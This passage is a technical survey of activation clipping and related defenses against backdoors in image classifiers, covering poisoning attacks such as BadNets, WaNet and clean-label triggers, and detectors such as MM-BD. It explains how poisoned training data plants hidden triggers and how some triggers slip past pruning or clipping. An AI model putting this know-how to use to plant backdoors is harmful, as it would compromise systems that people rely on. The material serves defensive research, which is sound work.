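# Activation clipping as a defense against backdoors in neural networks

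## Backdoors, neuron activations and what a cap does

Activation clipping is a way of disabling a backdoor in a neural network after someone else has trained it. A backdoor is a hidden behavior, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chooses, such as a small sticker in a photograph. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the best-known example in *BadNets*. Their network read American traffic signs about as accurately as one trained without a backdoor, but it misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

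Clipping puts a ceiling on the output of each neuron. It relies on the large-activation premise, which is that a trigger works by driving a few neurons to values that ordinary inputs never produce. If that is true, a ceiling just above the ordinary range should stop the trigger without affecting ordinary inputs. The premise fits some triggers much better than others.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

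Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the target class (the label the attacker wants for every triggered input) and adds them to the training set. The victim then trains the network as usual, adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. Because the content of the poisoned images points to the wrong label, only the trigger reliably predicts the label they carry, so the network learns to use it. The trigger is also easy to learn. As Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *MM-BD*, it looks the same in every poisoned image, while real birds differ in species, pose and lighting.

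An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a very small part of the training data. Wang and colleagues worked mostly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. With 500 poisoned images, they produced networks that gave the attacker's label to 99.9% of triggered test images. Accuracy on ordinary images was 91.6%, the same as without poison. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only about 50 poisoned faces in a training set of some 600,000 for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, and their attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the data.

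A dishonest company that trains networks for its customers can do more than this, because it controls the whole training procedure. It can change the training objective or even set weights by hand. Two of the triggers described below require that kind of control.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender here has downloaded or bought a trained network. They do not have the training set, so they cannot search it for poisoned images. They have no trustworthy network for the same task to compare with theirs, and they do not know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like. Measuring accuracy on clean images will not reveal a backdoor. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a backdoor, and sometimes below it.

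The defender has the network, including all its weights, and a small set of trigger-free examples called the clean set. This set can be as small as 20 images per class, or 200 images in total for CIFAR-10. The defender can run these images through the network and record every neuron's activations. They have no triggered images, so they must judge which activations are abnormal using only the clean examples. The network may also have no backdoor, in which case the repair must do little harm.

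### Activations, logits and margins

A neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result, for one input, is the neuron's activation. In most image classifiers the simple function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones as they are:

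$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=\max(0,s).$$

A ReLU neuron's output can't go below zero but has no upper limit, so nothing in the network's design prevents an output that is normally around 2 from reaching 9 or 90.

Most neurons in image classifiers are in convolutional layers. In these layers, a filter (a small block of weights) slides across the picture and computes an activation at every position, producing a grid called a feature map. Because the same filter produces every value in the grid, the values should have the same range across the picture, so clipping defenses usually apply a single bound to each feature map.

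The last layer produces one score per class, the logit, and the network answers with the class whose logit is highest. (A further step turns logits into probabilities, without changing the order.) If $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$, the margin of that class is its lead over the best of the others:

$$f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c} f_k(x).$$

A trigger has to make the target class's margin positive even on images with strong evidence for another class. It can do this only by changing the activations between the input and the output, so a defender can intervene there.

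Three percentages describe how well a defense works. Clean accuracy (ACC) is accuracy on trigger-free test inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only inputs from other classes, since a model could label a picture of a bird "bird" without responding to the trigger. Poisoned-sample accuracy (PACC) is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. PACC is needed as well as ASR because a defense can stop the model from giving the attacker's label without restoring the true one. For example, if a repaired sign reader took every stickered stop sign for a warning sign, and that was not the attacker's label, its ASR and PACC would both be zero, and the car would still not stop.

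### Seven ways to build the attack

Experiments on image classifiers repeatedly use the same few attacks. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the simplest attack replaces a 3-by-3 square, or nine of the 1,024 pixels, with a fixed patch of random noise. This patch is called the BadNet trigger, after the 2017 paper.

The blended patch covers the same small square, but each pixel in it is 80% original image and 20% pattern. Chen and colleagues, who introduced blending, spread their pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon, for instance) over the entire image, while the clipping experiments confine it to the small square. For the single-pixel trigger, Wang and colleagues brighten one pixel by 75 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

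The chessboard pattern instead brightens every second pixel across the whole image by only 3 on the same scale. Nobody would notice this, but it adds up to 1,536 units in each color channel (half of the 1,024 pixels, times 3), about twenty times what the single pixel receives.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as the trigger instead of adding a pattern. It shifts a coarse grid of points by small random amounts, smooths the shifts over the whole image, and applies the same warp to every image that carries the trigger. People asked to pick out the altered images were wrong on 28% of the pictures they saw, compared with 7.4% when the trigger was a patch. The attacker controls the training and also trains the network on randomly warped images with their correct labels, so that it learns to respond only to the chosen warp.

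Input-specific triggers have no common pattern to look for. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes an attack in which a second network, trained jointly with the classifier, generates a different trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image usually fails on another. On CIFAR-10, the matching trigger succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the classifier still gave the right label to 88% of images carrying a trigger made for a different image.

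Clean-label poisoning differs from other backdoor attacks in how the attacker plants the backdoor; the trigger itself can be an ordinary patch. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the data finds no mislabeled pictures. When Turner and colleagues stamped a patch on correctly labeled images without changing them further, the attack passed 50% success for only one class, even with a quarter of the images poisoned. The network could already classify those images by their normal content, so it didn't need to learn the patch. Turner and colleagues then distorted the poisoned images slightly to make them hard to classify, which left the patch as the easier clue. Clean-label attacks can still require many poisoned images. In the 2022 experiments of Wang and colleagues, one succeeded on 11% of triggered images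 at a poisoning rate of 0.4% and needed a rate of 25% to reach 94%.

### The cap, and a case where it works

The clipping rule itself fits on one line. If $h$ is a neuron's activation and $z$ its bound, the clipped network uses

$$\bar h=\min(h,z)$$

instead of $h$. Below the bound nothing changes. Above it, the neuron's output is $z$ however hard the input drives it. A ReLU already has a floor, so Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, need only add the ceiling. The published methods differ mainly in how they learn $z$ from the clean set.

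In a hypothetical example, an image's true class has a logit of 10 and the attacker's target class has a logit of 6. One neuron, inactive on this image, feeds the target logit with a weight of 0.8. Its activation never exceeds 2.2 on clean data. When the attacker adds the trigger, the activation rises to 9, which adds 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 to the target logit. The target logit is now 13.2, so the network predicts the target class. Clipping the activation at 2.2 reduces the contribution to 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76. The target logit then reaches only 7.76, and the network predicts the true class. Clipping doesn't affect clean images, because this neuron's activation never exceeds the bound on them.

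Clipping doesn't correct every triggered image, though. The trigger still adds 1.76, so an image whose true class led by only 1.5 would still get the wrong label. The defender could lower the bound to 1, but that would also clip the neuron's activation on clean images where it falls between 1 and 2.2.

Two older repairs would treat this neuron differently from clipping, which limits extreme activations but keeps every neuron and leaves the weights unchanged. Pruning, as Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg describe it in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), deletes the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean inputs, along with any useful function they serve. Fine-tuning retrains the weights on clean examples and usually needs more of them than clipping does to preserve accuracy.

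### A case where it does nothing

Now suppose the trigger acts on 100 neurons, each with the same weight of 0.8 and the same bound of 2.2. Each neuron's activation is 1.5 on the untriggered image, and the trigger raises it by 0.06 to 1.56. Together, these increases add 100 × 0.8 × 0.06 = 4.8 to the target logit. This is more than the lead of 4, so the label flips again, even though every activation is still well below its bound.

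| Situation | True class | Target class | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 10 | 6 | true |
| One neuron jumps to 9 | 10 | 13.2 | target |
| The same, bound at 2.2 | 10 | 7.76 | true |
| 100 neurons rise by 0.06 | 10 | 10.8 | target |
| The same, bound at 2.2 | 10 | 10.8 | target |

Tightening the bounds would not work well here. Stopping the trigger on this image would require bounds below 1.55, well inside the range that clean images use, and the same trigger would still work on any image where the neurons' activations started lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the chessboard trigger works in roughly this way, by moderately changing the activations of many neurons.

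The large-activation premise combines the claim that the trigger pushes a neuron beyond its clean range with the claim that only a few neurons carry the effect. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a single neuron with a weight of 8 could flip the label by rising from 1.5 to 2.1. That adds 4.8 to its weighted output but keeps its activation under the bound, so the small number of neurons does not by itself help the defender.

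Clipping can also fail when activations jump by a large amount, because it limits each neuron's activation but not the sum across neurons. Suppose several neurons, each with weight 0.8, jump from 1.5 to 9 and are all clipped at 2.2. Each still rises by 0.7, which adds 0.56 to the target logit. Seven of them add 3.92, and the true class stays ahead. With eight, the total is 4.48, and the target class overtakes the true class.

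## 2018 to 2022: Where the idea of an unusually active backdoor neuron came from

The idea that backdoor neurons are unusually active began with an observation about which neurons a trigger activates. Gu and colleagues noticed that some neurons in their backdoored networks were inactive on clean images and became active when the trigger appeared. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a face recognizer and a speech recognizer. Their explanation was that a network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and training on poisoned data puts the backdoor into the unused ones. If so, a defender who has never seen the trigger can still find the backdoor neurons by looking for those that are inactive on clean data.

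### Quiet neurons and strong ones

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored networks. The trigger was a pair of sunglasses for the face recognizer, a noise pattern for the spoken-digit recognizer, and a Post-it note for the traffic-sign detector. They pruned the last convolutional layer of each network, starting with the least active neurons, and stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs, where any wrong label counted as a success.

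This result fits the idea that backdoor activations are "large" if that means outside the neuron's clean range, which is what matters for clipping. A neuron that is normally near zero leaves that range as soon as it responds to the trigger, even if its activation is not extreme for its layer. The result provides much less evidence about whether backdoor neurons are "few". The ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed, but the first ones removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so these percentages don't show how many neurons carried the backdoor.

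Liu and colleagues then defeated their own pruning defense by training the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. They pointed out that a ReLU network can encode a backdoor in how strongly a neuron fires, not only in which neurons fire. This is an early statement of the idea that clipping relies on. They also noted that a trigger might suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, which an upper limit on activations would not prevent. They did not measure how often either happens.

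Whether backdoor neurons stay quiet on clean inputs also depends on how the attacker trains the network. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, trained the sunglasses backdoor with other settings, such as a different learning rate, and found that clean inputs activated the backdoor neurons too. In their tests, pruning followed by fine-tuning left the sunglasses trigger with an ASR of 96% and brought the ASR below 20% for only one of nine backdoored networks.

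The Trojaning attack, which a different group published in 2018, produces large activations by design. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the attacker selects certain neurons in a finished network, optimizes the trigger to increase their activation, and then retrains the network to complete the backdoor. The attacker does not need the original training data. Because the attacker optimizes the trigger to activate the chosen neurons, their strong response is not evidence about ordinary poisoning, where the attacker picks a patch first and training determines which neurons respond to it and how strongly.

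Some of the same researchers used a related idea for defense in 2019. Their scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), raises the activation of one neuron at a time on clean inputs and checks whether the network then gives the same label regardless of the input. It assumes that one neuron is enough to produce the attacker's label whatever else the input contains. Veldanda and Garg found that ABS failed when a backdoor needed several input features together. Even where ABS succeeds, it shows only that a high value in that neuron would produce the attacker's label. Because the defender sets that value, the scan doesn't measure how high the trigger would drive it.

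### Comparing activations with and without the trigger

The direct test is to add the trigger to an image and see what changes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, did this with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained on German traffic signs in 43 classes with a small square as the trigger. They summarized the activations in the last convolutional layer with three norms, which are different ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers $a$:

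$$\|a\|_1=\sum_i |a_i|,\qquad \|a\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2},\qquad \|a\|_\infty=\max_i |a_i|.$$

All three were larger with the trigger, and the increase was clearest in the last one, which is simply the largest single value.

In a hypothetical set of 128 activations all equal to 1, raising one activation to 10 increases the L1 norm by 7% (from 128 to 137) and the L2 norm by 33% (from 11.3 to 15.1), while the L∞ norm grows tenfold. If the same total increase of 9 were spread evenly over all 128 activations, every norm would grow by 7%. A difference mainly in the largest value therefore suggests that a few values rise a lot, which is the large-activation premise.

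This finding calls for caution because it comes from one network with one trigger. Also, a small square covers only a few positions in the picture, so a few very large values could come from the same spot in many feature maps and therefore involve many filters.

Xu and colleagues then deleted neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. They began at 32.3, the highest value they had seen on clean images, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high. They had to lower the threshold to 7 to reduce the ASR from 81.6% to 48.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.2%. At a threshold of 6, the ASR was still 43.0%, and clean accuracy had fallen to 91.4%. A single threshold for a whole layer is imprecise because an activation of 10 may be normal for one neuron and abnormally high for another. This is a reason to give each feature map its own bound, as the later clipping methods do.

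*CatchBackdoor* (2021) reports that activations in other backdoored models also rose significantly when the input contained the trigger, and that the trigger's size and location made little difference.

### Accounts that do not rest on size

Three methods from 2021 and 2022 locate backdoor neurons without relying on how active they are. All three work well against common attacks, so a defender can succeed without assuming that backdoor neurons have large activations. Each also offers some evidence about whether backdoor neurons are few.

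Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked at sensitivity to changes in the weights. They multiplied the weights $w$ of each neuron by a factor $1+\delta$ and its added constant $b$ by a factor $1+\xi$, and chose these factors to do as much damage as possible on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

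Here $L$ is the network's error on the clean set, $n$ is the number of neurons, $\epsilon$ is the largest relative change allowed, and $\odot$ means that each neuron gets its own factor. They compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers that used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design. One had no backdoor, one had a backdoor triggered by the BadNet patch, and one had a backdoor with input-specific triggers. For the same $\epsilon$, the two backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and in most of those errors they predicted the target class, although no image contained a trigger.

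In Wu and Wang's explanation, the backdoor neuron is again quiet, with an output close to zero on clean images, and slightly larger weights can be enough to activate it. This involves a rise in activation, but they measured how easily changing the weights changes the label. They did not measure how strongly a real trigger activates the neuron, so their results don't show whether that activation is unusually large.

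To repair a network, they learned a mask between 0 and 1 for every neuron that kept the network accurate on clean images, both with its weights unchanged and under the worst-case change to them. They then deleted the neurons with masks below 0.2. With 500 clean images, this reduced the ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4.0% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

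Wu and Wang had to delete about 5% of the neurons in a ResNet-18, or roughly 240 of 4,810 if each filter counts as one neuron. This is an upper limit, since some of the deleted neurons may have had nothing to do with the backdoor. In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second layer cut the ASR to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99%. Deleting 150 neurons in a later, fully connected layer left the ASR at 4.4% and accuracy at 92%. A backdoor can therefore depend on very few neurons in one layer and on many in another.

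Zheng and colleagues started from the fact that a small trigger has a big effect. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs, so it is the steepest rate at which the output can change. They applied this to each filter separately, treating its feature map as a function of the image. The exact constant is hard to calculate, but an upper bound follows from the weights alone. It is the size of the filter's own weights multiplied by the most that each earlier layer can stretch its input. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every filter in a layer, so comparing filters within a layer only requires their own weights. The defender needs no data at all.

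They checked whether steep filters are the ones that respond to the trigger by measuring what they call the trigger-activated change,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k(x)-F_k(\delta(x))\big\|_2,$$

where $F_k(x)$ is the feature map of filter $k$, $\delta(x)$ is now the image with the trigger added, and $D$ is a set of test images. In a ResNet-18 with the BadNet patch, some layers contained a few filters with an extremely high change, and most of these also had an abnormally high Lipschitz bound. Zheng and colleagues deleted every filter whose bound was more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. With a cutoff of five standard deviations on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9%.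 Input-specific triggers were the hardest, with 9.9% and 8.7% remaining.

The small number of outlying filters supports "few", at least for the patch. The support for "large" is weaker than it looks, because the trigger-activated change is a distance, so a filter whose output drops scores as high as one whose output rises by the same amount. A filter's output can also change a lot and stay inside its clean range, where a cap has no effect.

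In another 2022 paper, *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues looked at how a neuron's values are distributed across many images. They took the largest value in each feature map before the ReLU. An ordinary neuron's values form a single peak, close to a Gaussian distribution, and adding the trigger hardly moves it. In a backdoor neuron, the values from triggered images form a second peak at some distance from the first.

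A defender without triggered images cannot see the second hump, but it may leave a trace. Many networks use batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's values with a mean and variance recorded during training. If the training data contained triggered images, the record includes them. The defender can compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the clean set and compare them with the recorded $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$, using a standard measure of the difference between two Gaussian distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

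$$D_{KL}=\log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}-\frac12.$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that a neuron has one value per image, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images. The trigger raises its values by 5, and 10% of the training images are poisoned. The recorded mean is then 0.5 and the recorded variance 3.25, which gives a score of 0.28, while an unaffected neuron scores 0. If the trigger instead lowers the values by 5, the score is still 0.28. The method would find both neurons, but a ceiling on activations could help only with the first. The two-hump account is therefore evidence that triggers move certain neurons' values a long way, but it doesn't show in which direction.

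With 500 clean images, deleting the neurons with outlying scores reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 0.6% and 7.0% on seven CIFAR-10 attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point each time. Bringing the ASR below 10% required deleting two or three neurons for the patch and blended triggers, 13 for WaNet, and 71 for the clean-label attack. Since 71 neurons are only 1.5% of the network, this is good evidence that backdoors depend on few neurons, though the number clearly varies with the attack.

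Zheng and colleagues also tried two of the earlier rules on the same backdoored networks. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the all-to-all version of the patch attack, the target label for each image is the class after its true one. The reflection trigger imitates a reflection in glass.

| Attack | No defense | Delete by largest activation | Delete by sensitivity to weights | Delete by batch-normalization mismatch |
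|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Patch, all-to-all | 93.9 | 6.7 | 86.2 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label | 98.8 | 98.8 | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| WaNet | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Blended | 99.6 | 99.8 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Reflection | 98.4 | 98.5 | 27.0 | 6.5 |
| Input-specific | 97.9 | 88.5 | 10.6 | 0.6 |

Deleting neurons according to their largest activation failed on six of the seven attacks. This is stronger evidence against the deletion rule than against the premise that backdoor neurons are unusually active. If the premise is right, the unusually large activations appear only when the trigger is present, so a defender who doesn't have the trigger will struggle to find the neurons that produce them. Clipping avoids this problem by bounding every neuron's activation, which doesn't require identifying the backdoor neurons.

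### What later neuron studies changed

Later comparisons of clean and triggered inputs mostly support the claim that backdoor activations are large. *UNIT* (2024) compares 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images in a backdoored ResNet-18 and reports significantly higher activations on the triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, activations on the two groups were indistinguishable. The comparison covers only neurons already selected as responsible for the backdoor, so it measures how much their activations rise but not how many such neurons there are.

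*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) makes a weaker claim. It describes a change in activations across a whole layer, which can include decreases. The change follows a similar pattern for different triggered images and is almost absent in a clean classifier. *PBP* (2024) extends the observation to classifiers that detect malicious software, where the activations of backdoor neurons also had a different distribution when the trigger was present.

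Later work has supported the sensitivity account. In *BAN* (2024), Xu, Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that compared norms, also changed the weights of backdoored networks and saw clean images shift to the target class. Their detector, which relies on this effect, correctly classified 97% of CIFAR-10 networks as backdoored or clean, averaged over three network designs and six conditions (five attacks and no backdoor).

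*BAN* also gives reason to doubt that every backdoor has a conspicuous neuron. Xu and colleagues learned a mask that divides the 8,192 values in the last feature layer of a ResNet-18 into those that support the correct label and the rest. They then passed only the rest to the final layer and measured the error. The error was small for the patch and blended triggers (0.26 and 0.20), so the remaining values were still enough to classify most images correctly. It was between 2.25 and 2.80 for WaNet, input-specific triggers and a trigger that reduces an image's range of colors. They concluded that the simplest triggers leave the least prominent features at this depth, and that defenses tuned to strong features can miss them.

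This conclusion needs some care because an error near 2.30, the result of guessing evenly among ten classes, can mean that the remaining values carry almost no information. For input-specific triggers, the mask had already assigned 96% of its possible total to the first group, which left very little in the second. Xu and colleagues give the same reason for dismissing a high error for the patch in another version of the test. The masks also come from clean images, so the experiment does not measure how far a trigger raises an activation. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a visible patch must also stand out in the last layers.

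Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deleted filters one at a time from ResNet-18 networks and measured how much each deletion hurt performance on clean images and the backdoor. Across six attacks, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of the same importance to the ordinary task, although some filters served both purposes. This agrees with the Lipschitz account, which also compares weights within a layer, but it is only indirect evidence about activations. A filter with large weights can produce large outputs, but its output also depends on its input, and batch normalization rescales it afterwards.

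Li and colleagues also found that penalizing large weights removed the patch and WaNet backdoors but did not fully remove two more advanced ones, DFST and LIRA. They suggest that the backdoor filters in those networks may have small weights, which makes them hard to tell apart from filters the network doesn't need. In their comparison, the earlier methods did not fully remove either backdoor. Deleting filters by their Lipschitz bound left an ASR of 59% for DFST and 61% for LIRA, far above the 2.8% average that the method's inventors had reported for seven other attacks. Deleting by sensitivity to weights left about 20% for each.

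Their method first reduces the weights that ordinary classification depends on, which makes small backdoor filters easier to see, and then deletes 30 neurons from each network, or about 0.6% of the neurons in a ResNet-18. The average attack success rate over ten attacks fell from 98.8% to 4.0%, with 9.7% remaining for LIRA and 20.4% for DFST. The deletions disabled most of these backdoors, including some whose neurons probably do not have large weights.

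## 2022: The first learned bounds, and the trigger they missed

In *Universal Post-Training Backdoor Detection*, later renamed *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) capped the activation of every neuron in several layers instead of deleting neurons. They learned the caps from clean images. This clipping is the paper's repair method, Maximum-Margin Backdoor Mitigation (MM-BM). The paper also introduces a detector, Maximum-Margin Backdoor Detection (MM-BD), which detects whether a network has a backdoor and which class the backdoor targets. Both methods are based on the idea that a network overfits a trigger that appears repeatedly in its training data. That idea leads fairly directly to a prediction about logits, but less directly to one about the neurons that MM-BM clips.

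### Why a repeated trigger should widen the margin

The same trigger has to outweigh the real content of every poisoned image. Wang and colleagues argue that training therefore overfits the trigger in two ways. It raises the target logit, through abnormally large activations in the neurons that feed it, and it lowers the logit of every other class. Both changes widen the target class's margin.

They concluded that the target class should have a much larger maximum margin than any other class. If $t$ is the target class, then for every other class $c$,

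$$\max_{x}\Big[f_t(x)-\max_{k\neq t}f_k(x)\Big]\ \gg\ \max_{x}\Big[f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}f_k(x)\Big].$$

Here $x$ can be any image with valid pixel values, including one that looks like noise to a person.

To make the effect visible, they built a toy problem with points in a plane instead of images. It had three classes with 500 training points each. They trained one network with 10 poisoned points added and another with 100. Both networks classified nearly 91% of clean test points correctly. The attack succeeded on 92% of triggered points with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. In both networks the target class had an abnormally large maximum margin, and it stood out more with 100 poisoned points.

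They checked whether the other logits were lower in a backdoored CIFAR-10 network with a single-pixel trigger and "deer" as the target class. Starting from noise, they searched for the input that maximized the deer logit, then did the same in a network without a backdoor. The other logits were much lower in the backdoored network, although the search aimed only to raise the deer logit. The comparison covers only one network of each kind, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

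### The trigger alone is worth 2τ

Wang and colleagues also give a short derivation for a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f_c(x)=w_c\cdot x$. Suppose that after training the classifier gives every training image its label with a margin of at least $\tau$. Let $x_s$ be a clean image from class $s$, and let the attacker add a trigger $v$ to it and label the result $t$. The poisoned image then satisfies

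$$w_t\cdot(x_s+v)-w_s\cdot(x_s+v)\ \ge\ \tau,$$

and the clean image satisfies

$$w_s\cdot x_s-w_t\cdot x_s\ \ge\ \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels everything that involves $x_s$:

$$w_t\cdot v-w_s\cdot v\ \ge\ 2\tau.$$

So the trigger with no picture underneath gives the target class a lead of at least $2\tau$ over class $s$. If $\tau$ is 5, for example, the trigger has to cancel the true class's lead of at least 5 and then give the target class a lead of at least 5, for a total change of at least 10.

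The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove the inequality between maximum margins. It shows that the trigger's margin is at least $2\tau$ and that the margin of an ordinary training image is at least $\tau$. These are both lower bounds, but the detector compares maxima. In a network where $\tau$ is 5, a picture of a truck could still have a margin of 30, and then "truck" could have a larger maximum margin than the target class.

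The result also applies only to source classes, the classes whose images the attacker poisoned. If the attacker poisons only pictures of cats, the target class is guaranteed a lead over "cat" but not over "dog" or "truck". A margin is a lead over every other class, so the guarantee covers it only if the attacker poisons images from all nine other classes. This may partly explain why MM-BD found backdoors with nine source classes more often than backdoors with one. For the BadNet patch, for example, it found all of the backdoors with nine source classes and 90% of those with one.

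A more serious limitation for clipping is that the derivation describes a linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons, so it can't show that any neuron has an abnormally large activation. In a deep network, the same lead of $2\tau$ could come from a large increase in one neuron's activation or from small increases across hundreds of neurons. MM-BD works in either case, but MM-BM works only in the first.

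Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), two of whom helped invent the method, have since criticized its comparison between classes. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, they point out that some classes are so easy to recognize that their margins are naturally extreme. Such a class can cause a false alarm in a clean network, and in a backdoored network it can hide the target class by having a similarly extreme margin. If the attacker poisons very few images, the trigger may also be too weak to stand out.

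Yang and colleagues explain the problem with another linear model, in which an ordinary class's weights are a combination of its clean training images, and the target class's weights also include a contribution from the trigger. If inputs have length 1, the highest logit a class can reach is the length of its weight vector. If the target class has an ordinary part of length 3 and a trigger part of length 2 at right angles to it, its highest logit is $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx 3.6$, which is lower than that of an ordinary class whose weights have length 4. When the search is limited to inputs at right angles to the class's own clean images, the highest logit falls to 0 for the ordinary class but only to 2 for the target class. Yang and colleagues turn this restriction into a penalty that can be added to MM-BD and other detectors, but MM-BD then needs clean images, which the original version does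 not.

### Searching for the largest margin

MM-BD estimates each class's maximum margin by gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the margin, keeping them within the valid range. Wang and colleagues ran this from 30 random starting images for each class and kept the largest margin they found. They then set aside the largest of the $K$ class values, $r_{\max}$, and fitted a Gamma distribution (a common choice for positive numbers) to the rest. If $H_0(r)$ is the share of that distribution below $r$, the p-value is

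$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

and the detector reports a backdoor when $p$ is below 0.05. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of several ordinary values is likely to be fairly high. With ten classes, a value above 99% of the fitted distribution gives $p\approx 0.09$, which is not enough. A value above 99.5% of it gives $p\approx 0.04$, which is.

On CIFAR-10, they tested five triggers, each with one source class and with nine, and trained 30 networks for each combination. MM-BD identified the backdoor and its target class in 77% to 100% of the networks, depending on the attack. It found the chessboard trigger in 87% of the networks with one source class and in 90% of those with nine. It raised false alarms on 13% of clean networks. The threshold should allow only 5%, but with ten classes the distribution is fitted to only nine numbers. Across all the CIFAR-10 networks, tightening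 the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms and reduced the detection rate from 91% to 82%.

The results for clean-label poisoning fit the overfitting argument well, because MM-BD detected the backdoor from the margin more often when networks had learned the trigger more reliably. As the attacker poisoned more images and the attack success rate (ASR) rose, MM-BD detected 1, 6, 8 and then all of the ten networks.

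A network without a backdoor can also have a large maximum margin. Wang and colleagues trained a clean network with an extra reward for a large maximum margin in the class "truck". Its test accuracy was a normal 91.4%, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. As they point out, an honest trainer would have no reason to add this reward. But severe class imbalance in clean training data, which can occur by accident, also caused false alarms. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The reviewers' two main reservations were the false alarms on datasets with few classes and the detector's weakness against attackers who control training.

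### Learning the smallest harmless bounds

MM-BM replaces the logits $f_c(x)$ with $\bar f_c(x;Z)$, the logits of the same network after clipping. $Z$ stands for all the bounds together and $z_l$ for the list of bounds in layer $l$. The aim is to make the bounds as small as possible without losing too much clean accuracy:

$$\min_{Z}\ \sum_{l}\|z_l\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[y=\arg\max_{c}\bar f_c(x;Z)\big]\ \ge\ \pi.$$

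$D$ is the clean set, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the clipped network gives image $x$ its true label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The constraint therefore requires the clipped network to reach an accuracy of at least $\pi$ on the clean set, and Wang and colleagues set $\pi$ to 0.95. In the first version of the paper, $D$ contains only images that the unclipped network classifies correctly, so $\pi$ is the minimum share of them that the clipped network must still classify correctly.

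Despite the method's name, this optimization problem does not include a margin. MM-BM lowers all the bounds and assumes that, because the trigger produces large activations, clipping will disrupt it more than ordinary images. Its 2023 successor added the margin to the objective.

The constraint is awkward to use directly because accuracy changes only in jumps, when an image switches from one label to another. Between jumps, it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Wang and colleagues minimized a smooth substitute instead:

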